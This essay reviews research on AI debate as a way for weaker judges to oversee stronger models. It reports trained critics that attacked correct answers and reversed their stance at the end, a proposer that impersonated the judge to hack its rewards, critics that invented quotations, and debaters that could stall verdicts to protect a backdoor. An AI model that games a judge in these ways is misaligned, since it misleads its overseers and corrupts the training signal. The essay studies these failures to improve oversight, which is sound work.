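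It might even do better by always agreeing with the judge than by always telling the truth. Take 100 questions on which the judge starts out right about 60, and suppose again that debates correct *c* of the wrong beliefs and overturn *d* of the right ones. The two strategies then win this many debates:

- always defending the truth: (60 − *d*) + *c*
- always defending the judge's initial view: (60 − *d*) + (40 − *c*)

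The truth wins more often only if *c* is above 20, meaning that debates must correct more than half of the judge's wrong beliefs. This threshold is one half whatever the judge's initial accuracy, and *d* does not affect it. Mainstream judges corrected about 45 percent, so in 100 debates a debater who always took their side would have won about 75, and one who always told the truth about 71. These estimates are too rough to establish that flattery wins more often, but honesty evidently had no large advantage, even in debates that made the judges more accurate.

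Flattery of this kind isn't steering, and it doesn't require obfuscation. Neither study tested obfuscation. In the COVID-19 debates, an opponent with reliable sources could look up most false claims. In the debates about moral dilemmas, each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and the questions had no agreed right answer. But obfuscation would give flattery a much larger advantage over telling the truth. If the honest debater can't find the flaw and the judge learns nothing, *c* and *d* are both zero. A debater who always tells the truth then wins 60 debates in 100, while one who always agrees with the judge wins all of them.

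## Training a critic against a fixed judge

Neither of those studies trained its debaters on the judge's verdicts. A debater trained this way can learn, over tens of thousands of debates, which kinds of speech persuade a particular judge. In an experiment published in July 2026, an AI critic learned to attack answers harshly whether or not they contained a mistake, and the judge began rejecting correct answers. Yet the system that wrote the answers kept getting better at mathematics.

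### Proposer, critic and judge

In each debate, a proposer answered a question from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a critic attacked the answer. A judge then decided whether the answer was valid. The proposer and the critic were the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training changed only the debaters. The two-turn version ended with the critique, while the four-turn version added a reply from the proposer and a final speech from the critic.

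The experimenters also trained the proposer in two ways without a critic. They expected training on the judge's verdicts on the answer alone to do worst, and training on the true answers to do best.

Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished between the two baselines, as the experimenters had hoped. With Qwen itself as the judge, the runs finished too close together to separate. That judge could already classify almost every answer correctly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

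After about 50 steps of the four-turn run (each step used 512 debates), the Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to call every proposal incomplete, or "not sufficient as a proof", in strong emotional language. In the four-turn version, it also learned to say at first that the proposal appeared correct and then declare it wrong in the final speech. The early agreement presumably left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and the rules gave the proposer no chance to answer the reversal. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

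The last speaker also won in the valve example, by choosing which true fact to reveal. Here the critic could win without any facts, because the judge believed accusations that nobody had answered. The experimenters suggest having both debaters write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is unfounded. They don't know whether these changes would work or whether the critic would find another way to trick the judge.

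### The role sets the direction

The critic always has to persuade the judge that the answer is wrong, so it is the dishonest debater when the answer is correct and the honest debater otherwise.

A fully steered judge would reject a correct answer and accept a similar-looking wrong one. Late in the critic's training, the Llama judge would tend to reject both. An erased judge would also treat the two answers alike, but it would keep to its prior, whereas the critic's statements had moved the Llama judge away from its earlier verdicts.

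The critic controls the verdict, but its role fixes which verdict it pushes for. A dishonest proposer can't use the same trick to get a false answer accepted. The critic's control damages completeness because it makes true answers lose.

The critic's reward gives it no reason to stop attacking correct answers. The critic gains whatever the proposer loses, so if harsh criticism defeats a correct answer nine times out of ten, a critic that honestly agreed with the answer would give up a likely win.

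### Why the proposals kept improving

A judge that rejects most correct answers can still reward correctness. In a hypothetical case, a judge accepts 10 percent of correct answers and 2 percent of wrong ones. It rejects 90 percent of correct answers, but a correct answer still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

The training method uses that difference. The proposer attempts each question eight times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If four attempts are correct and four are wrong, the average reward is 0.06. Correct attempts earn, on average, 0.04 more than that and wrong ones 0.04 less, so training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. If the judge becomes harsher towards all eight attempts by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change.

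The individual verdicts are much less useful for judging whether a particular answer is right. If the proposer is right 60 percent of the time, 93 percent of verdicts are rejections, and a rejection lowers the probability that the answer is correct only from 60 to 58 percent. An acceptance raises it to 88 percent, but acceptances are rare. Across the 512 debates in one training step, however, the 8-point difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers would be about four times its standard error, so a few hundred verdicts are enough to guide training.

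The table compares some invented judges, again assuming that 60 percent of proposals are correct. The reward gap is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 61% | +5 points |
| 10% | 2% | 45% | +8 points |
| 2% | 2% | 40% | 0 |
| 60% | 70% | 48% | −10 points |

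The lenient judge in the first row is right more often than the harsh one in the second, but its rewards favour correct answers less strongly. The judge in the last row is also right slightly more often than the harsh one, yet it would train the proposer to give wrong answers. In the third row, the critic is so effective that acceptance no longer depends on correctness, so the verdicts provide no training signal. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its own study of debate in 2026, notes that the proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's doesn't, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

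This could explain the July result, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the experimenters put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the baseline without a critic. They also didn't compare the trained critic with an untrained one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that the Qwen model had largely mastered these questions before training, and suggests that this is why the experimenters weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

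### When the proposer fools the judge

A positive reward gap helps only if giving correct answers is the easiest way to earn more reward. If the judge in the second row accepted 40 percent of answers that contained some trick, whether or not they were correct, the proposer would gain far more by learning the trick than by learning mathematics. Winning by exploiting a judge's weaknesses instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

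Researchers at Google DeepMind saw this happen when they trained a proposer without a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, answered competition-style mathematics questions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the questions itself. It voted on each answer eight times, so an answer with six favourable votes earned a reward of 0.75.

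The proposer learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments within its solutions, declaring the reasoning sound. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this about 90 percent of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The rewards the judge gave kept rising, but the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, and the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and that result. The gain was only about two points, but the researchers consider the lack of a later decline more important, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The comparison used three runs without a critic and four with one. The runs with a critic also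 had a learning rate a quarter as large, so the model changed less at each step, which may account for some of the delay in hacking.

The critic behaved much like the one in the July experiment. The researchers told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended on defeating the proposer. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of questions. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team describes critiques that insisted on a catastrophic flaw and were full of bold type and capital letters.

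These results all depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments with no limit, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed, as one would expect if the critic had closed the reward gap (third row of the table). However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

### Bad verdicts that still trained the proposer

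The DeepMind researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. In response, the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed the critic.

Giving the proposer a rebuttal made the judge take the mathematics into account again, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The proposer had the last word here, whereas in the longer version of the July experiment the critic had the last word and learned to exploit it. The two experiments used different models and questions, so this is only a hint that the value of an extra turn depends on who gets it.

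One test supports the distinction between a bad verdict and an uninformative reward more directly than the July experiment does. The researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and told the critic to persuade the weakened judge to give the wrong verdict every time. The proposer soon stopped following its instruction, because correct answers received more reward. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

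The team argues in its post that a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the proposer learns to be right, because developers keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. But the team also suggests that developers could sometimes run the full debate after training to catch bad behaviour. They would then need individual verdicts to be right, and a critic trained to attack everything would raise many false alarms.

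### Does the critic have to be trained?

In preliminary runs, the DeepMind researchers found that a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment, which used selection as a cheap substitute for training, found almost the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated after each exchange how likely the solution was to be right.

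Picking the solution that the judge rates highest out of *N* imitates a proposer trained to earn high ratings from the judge, and picking the most damaging critique imitates a trained critic. The study covered 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

On the programming questions, solutions picked by the judge's score alone were more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding one ordinary critique reversed the loss of accuracy, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also raised accuracy on the puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs. Picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference overall.

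Arcadia considers that last result inconclusive because noise would have hidden small effects. Selection is also much weaker than training. A proposer that trains on thousands of questions can learn a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge, and can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. Picking among 50 solutions to one question involves no such learning. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough against light pressure but fail over a long training run, which would make the two findings compatible.

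One of Arcadia's examples also shows that a critique can lead the judge to the right verdict for the wrong reason. The problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the proposed formula gives 6. A weak critique contained a faulty calculation that confirmed this figure, and the judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being correct. A stronger critique put the figure at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

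The formula is wrong, but so is the stronger critique, because the correct figure is 5. The first step always reaches a new neighbour. After that, each trip back through the centre takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other neighbour, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The judge rejected a wrong solution because of a wrong number, and it would have been just as vulnerable if the critic had used a wrong number against a correct solution.

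### A threshold for the judge

Palaestra Research's work centers on whether a judge checks a critic's claims. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extends the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* from code and logic to mathematics. The judge, a weaker model from the same company as the debaters, labels each answer correct or incorrect. The critic may agree with the proposer, and the experiments don't train any of the models.

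The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which is explained below. Higher scores are better. "Answer only" means the judge saw only the proposer's solution. In consultancy, the proposer then defended that solution.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
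| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows and conclude that it helps judges above some threshold of ability. But debate clearly beat showing the judge the answer alone in only four rows, and the gpt-oss judge did just as well in mathematics with no speeches.

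Whether a judge gains from debate seems to depend more on its ability to check a specific objection than on its ability to solve the problems. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about 13 percent of the logic puzzles on its own and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59 percent of the code problems and gained almost nothing. In one example from Elasky and colleagues, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrote out a table of checks, hallucinated a line of code that would have handled the zero, and dismissed the objection.

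### Choosing a score when the prior moves

Elasky and colleagues don't use accuracy as their main score because the protocols shift the judge's prior. A judge that hears only the proposer is more likely to agree with it. If the proposer is right 60.8 percent of the time, a judge that always agrees is 60.8 percent accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

A judge that always agrees gets a macro-F1 of only 0.378. Macro-F1 averages one score for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each score combines the share of answers of that kind that the judge recognised with how often it was right when it applied that label. This judge never labels an answer incorrect, so its score for incorrect answers is zero.

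Julian Michael, a co-author of the 2023 study of human debaters, objected that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because debate made the judge's verdicts more evenly split. A judge that guesses at random will usually score higher if it says "correct" half the time than if it says it 90 percent of the time. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, this effect would explain only about 1 point of the 14-point difference they had measured. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

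They also checked their results with Youden's J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, which is the same quantity as the reward gap. It is zero for any judge that guesses at random, however often that judge accepts answers. Debate widened the gap in all five rows, and for the Gemini pair it was about 28 points wider than under consultancy.

Michael's other objection was that this wasn't adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer. The study therefore doesn't show how its judges would cope with a critic trained to attack every answer, but there is reason to worry. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) of 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap must arise because critics make mistakes on harder questions.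 But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely adopting the critic's opinion, even though its prompt told it to check for itself.

### Unfounded criticism and hidden flaws

Unfounded criticism alleges a flaw that doesn't exist, whereas an obfuscated argument contains a real one. An honest debater facing unfounded criticism may know exactly why its answer is right and only need the judge to check. For example, a single check exposes a made-up quotation. A better judge would help much more against the July critic, which exploited the judge's gullibility, than against obfuscation, which exploits the difficulty of the problem.

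The two can still look the same to the judge, as they did to the payroll manager, because in both cases a critic insists that a long solution is wrong without naming an error the judge can confirm.

The judge could ignore any criticism that doesn't identify a specific error. The July critic's complaints about incomplete proofs would then have had no effect, but the judge would also ignore an honest critic that can't locate a real flaw. One of the prompts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tells a critic that can't find a mistake not to concede, because "isolating the mistake is difficult", and to point the judge to the part of the solution most worth checking. Deciding whether the judge should heed such warnings involves the same trade-off as choosing its default verdict.

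None of these four studies tested deliberately obfuscated arguments, but one program in Arcadia Alignment's study comes close. The program was wrong, and the critic suspected that the program's search method could miss the best solution. The critic tried small cases, calculated that the program handled them correctly, and could only say that a larger case might fail. On this question, picking the most damaging critiques made the chosen solutions less accurate. Without a counterexample, the most damaging critique was probably just the most insistent one, and a critic can be equally insistent about a correct program.

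## Letting the judge return no verdict

A judge who can't tell whether an insistent critic is right could decline to pick a winner. Researchers at Anthropic and New York University included this option in their plans for debate, and *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* presents it as a way to limit the harm from obfuscated arguments. The option helps a judge who realises that the debate has left them uninformed, but it does much less for a misled judge, because that judge thinks the question is settled.

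### A complete case or nothing

Under the Anthropic and NYU plan, a debate can end undecided if neither side gives the judge a complete, convincing argument. The judge weighs the whole transcript instead of one disputed step. The researchers accept that some questions will take enormous resources to settle and that others may be impossible to settle.

In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said the judge should stay at 50–50 if a debater answers every point its opponent raises but still doesn't give the judge full reason to believe its answer. He is content for many debates to go unresolved as long as the judge is right when they do resolve. He also wants the debater to have an opponent, because he doesn't trust people to check a single adviser's proof without error.

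In the 2018 proposal, the judge infers much more from an opponent's silence. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it, he has in effect admitted that she is right. This inference keeps debates short, but it fails when Bob knows that something is wrong and can't find it.

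Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, judges could fall back on deciding only when one side has given positive proof. They acknowledge that this gives up some of the 2018 rule's power. They hope to move back towards that rule as debaters improve and judges learn how skilled they are, because silence from a skilled opponent is stronger evidence.

Bowman describes the drawback more specifically: the approach can't establish the right answer if even the simplest argument for it is too complex for any human judge. No judge would read a complete proof of how many primes there are below a million, but under the 2018 rule the debaters can settle the count in about twenty splits. The positive-proof rule protects against hidden flaws, which the 2018 rule does not, but it gives up truths that take too long to prove.

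A judge who learns nothing from a debate should keep their prior probability, which may not be 50 percent. If they were 80 percent sure beforehand, they should still be 80 percent sure. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, this judge would score −1 on average for reporting 50 percent and −0.72 for reporting 80 percent. The problem hardly arose in their debates, where judges started near 50 percent, but in general "undecided" has to be a separate verdict that the judge can return alongside a probability.

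### One bridge, three rules

Suppose a town wants to know whether a bridge can carry heavy lorries. The bridge is strong enough, but the proof is a calculation with 1,000 steps, and the judge has time to check only ten. Alice argues that the bridge is strong and Bob argues that it is weak. Bob might only raise doubts, or he might present his own 1,000-step calculation with one error that neither debater can find. The judge initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the bridge is strong.

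The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which the bridge is weak, Alice's calculation contains the hidden error, and Bob can only insist that there must be one.

| Rule | Strong bridge, Bob only raises doubts | Strong bridge, Bob has an obfuscated argument | Weak bridge, Alice has an obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrefuted argument wins | Strong (right) | No winner | Strong (wrong) |
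| The prior decides | Weak (wrong) | Weak (wrong) | Weak (right) |
| Undecided without a complete case | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The first rule favours whoever brings the only long argument. If both sides bring one, the judge needs some other way to choose.

Under the second rule, the judge's prior picks the winner. If it were 70 percent, every verdict in that row would be "strong".

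If the judge returns "undecided", Bob can stop the judge from accepting a true claim but can't get a false one accepted. The judge learns nothing about the bridge but isn't misled about it.

### The power to block

Without a verdict, the town still has to either allow lorries on the bridge or ban them. If the bridge is currently closed to lorries, it stays closed, and Bob gets what he wanted without proving anything. If it is open, the lorries keep crossing, so stalling helps Alice even when the bridge is weak.

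A debater who prefers the default can therefore block any claim whose honest argument is too long for the judge to follow in full. Claims with short arguments can't be blocked this way, because the judge can check them whatever the opponent does. Suppose the town considers 100 proposed changes. Sixty are sound, and 25 of those have short arguments. If opponents block everything they can, the town adopts those 25 and loses the other 35 sound changes. It never makes a bad change, but it probably loses the good ones for which it most needed expert help.

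Blocking a verdict gives a debater less power than steering it, since blocking can only leave the default outcome in place. But that can still be dangerous. If one AI system accuses another of hiding a backdoor in some code, and the developer will ship the code unless someone proves the accusation, the accused system can protect a backdoor by stalling. The developer should choose the default by asking which mistake would be worse. If the default instead depends on how the question is worded, a debater who can influence the wording will choose it.

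Irving and colleagues would require debaters to justify a verdict of ignorance. In their example, two debaters disagree about who would win a long board game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says the game will take too long to settle, so they play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her.

This prevents a debater from pleading ignorance when the opponent has a short proof, but it doesn't help with the bridge. Bob would correctly say that the debate can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues recognise that debate is useless if a debater can successfully plead ignorance on every question. Developers would notice if that happened, but they might miss the opposite problem, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't show the judge this.

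### What an undecided debate should pay

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' scores must add up to zero even when the debate is undecided, so the developer only chooses how many points the side making the claim then loses to its opponent. Choosing 1 treats an unproven claim as defeated, and choosing −1 treats an unrefuted claim as the winner.

When both debaters have a claim to defend, the natural reward for no verdict is zero. The training runs in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* fit this choice, because they rewarded each debater with the difference between the judge's logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) for the two answers. That difference is zero when the judge considers both answers equally likely.

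If the system gets zero reward when a debate is uninformative, it has no incentive to flatter the judge by agreeing. It also gets no reward for telling the truth, so training doesn't teach it to be honest about those questions.

Dishonest debaters would still learn to seek undecided debates. A liar facing a short proof expects to score −1. If an undecided debate scores 0 and the liar can confuse the judge 40 percent of the time, its average rises to −0.6. A confused judge who must give a verdict would fall back on its prior. If the prior favors the truth, the liar gains nothing from confusion under a forced verdict, so allowing "undecided" gives it a reason to confuse the judge. If the prior favors the lie, allowing "undecided" reduces the liar's gain from confusion, since it scores 0 instead of 1.

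Kovařík has argued against penalising both debaters when a debate goes undecided, because the penalty can discourage them from pointing out real flaws. In his example, a debater notices a serious flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percent but carries a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debater would otherwise win half the time, and the gain is 5 percentage points when the judge isn't confused. If confusion counts as half a win, pointing out the flaw raises the average from 0.50 to 0.545 wins. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the average falls to 0.495, so the debater does better by not mentioning the flaw.

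Rewarding both debaters for an undecided debate would be worse, because they could earn the reward by stalling together. Irving and colleagues warn more generally that debaters may collude if the game is not zero-sum.

Michael and colleagues' scoring rule for their human debaters has a mild version of this problem. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its answer. At 50–50, both score −1. If the judge ends up 90 percent sure of one answer, the scores are −0.15 and −3.32. A debater equally likely to win or lose such a verdict averages −1.74, so it would prefer a stalemate. It would prefer a decisive debate only if it expected to win more than about 73 percent of the time. People competing for a place on a leaderboard may not have calculated this, but an AI system trained on the same score could learn it.

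### When every argument has a convincing reply

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed abandoning zero-sum scoring so that a losing debater would concede instead of continuing to argue. The judge rules after every turn. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems to refute the previous statement, and the refuted debater loses 2. A debater who then concedes loses no further points.

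The penalty of 2 matters because the debate may stop at any time. Suppose a losing debater makes a false reply that initially convinces the judge. There is a 10 percent chance that the debate ends before the opponent refutes it. If the penalty for being refuted were 1 point, the false reply would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, slightly more than conceding. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points on average.

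Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments that the same penalty can discourage an honest debater from refuting a false opening claim. The debater gains 1 point for the refutation, but then loses 2 if the other side finds a convincing false reply. If that happens more than half the time, the honest debater scores better by conceding, which leaves the false claim unrefuted. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

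Shah also objected more generally that if every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only stable strategy. In that case, nothing within the game separates honest arguments from dishonest ones, so either the first speaker's claim stands or the verdict depends on who speaks last. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post conceding that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring rule.

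He still hoped that convincing false replies would be harder to find than true ones, in which case training might produce honest replies first. That hope is weaker for obfuscated arguments, because nobody can find the true reply.

Demski had said that a judge who hears only opening statements will probably fail, because those statements can be dishonest. But Shah thought this was true only because the judge had to choose. A judge who could say "I don't know", with no reward or a split reward for the debaters, would accept only answers that came with a proof the judge could check.

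Demski replied that people are too easy to manipulate for this to work. He imagined an AI system that plans routes for a travelling salesman, and a person who approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. That person would never think of saying "I don't know". Shah saw the point, but thought his argument still worked if the judge always asked for the best objection to a claim before accepting it.

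Shah's option protects a judge who is uninformed and knows it, but the judge in Demski's example has been misled. The NYU debates give some support to Demski's worry. Judges were free to stay at 50–50 but, according to Bowman, confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 percent of questions. Irving and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't depend on judges knowing their own limits. Developers can ask for the judge's opinion after different statements, and if the judge is still switching sides at the end, the debate hasn't worked. They could then declare the debate undecided, even if the judge feels sure. The check would miss a judge who was misled early and never wavered.

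### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that it is safe to let an AI agent do research inside a sealed data centre. One of its key assumptions is that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments. The post version lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of four ingredients for training on the right objective.

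The sketch compares debate with an infeasible procedure called M, which would write out every argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges about all of them. M would expose a hidden flaw, but a debate follows only one line of argument and may miss it. The safety case depends on debate giving nearly the same answers as M, so that the agent's share of wrong answers stays below some limit, *ε*. The sketch then argues that an agent with so few errors couldn't take the *Z* bad actions that sabotage would require.

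If obfuscated arguments only left the judge uninformed, developers could weaken the first requirement. *ε* counts wrong answers but not missing ones, so debate would have to agree with M only when the debate returned an answer. The sketch already treats unstable arguments this way, since prover-estimator debate is expected to return no answer for them.

In the version of the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later published, however, the prover always answers yes or no, and it loses most of its reward if its argument is unstable. Developers would need some way to recognise these cases and discard the answers.

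An uninformed judge who has to choose a verdict still makes mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of the agent's actions lead to debates from which the judge learns nothing, and the judge's prior is wrong in 40 percent of those. That allows 40 bad actions in every 1,000. If sabotage takes 30, the safety case fails even though no debate has misled anyone. According to the sketch, random errors by judges should cancel out during training, but a mistaken belief that most judges share is a systematic error and would remain.

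The sketch also assumes that every error is as harmful as possible. Developers might relax that assumption if the agent could get away with errors only on questions where the judge's prior was already wrong, but they would need evidence that the agent couldn't seek out those questions.

Finally, the safety case would need a harmless default for undecided debates. It has one for the agent's finished research paper, which developers would use only if it passed all *n* debates. This makes honest work easy to block. A sound paper with a 95 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent debates has only a 36 percent chance of passing them all. Throwing away a sound paper wastes the agent's work but does no other damage.

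The agent's actions inside the data centre are harder to protect. Developers would use debates about those actions to retrain the agent. The debates would usually happen after the agent had acted, so an undecided verdict would come too late to stop it. Such a verdict would also carry no reward or penalty, so the agent would have no reason to act differently next time.
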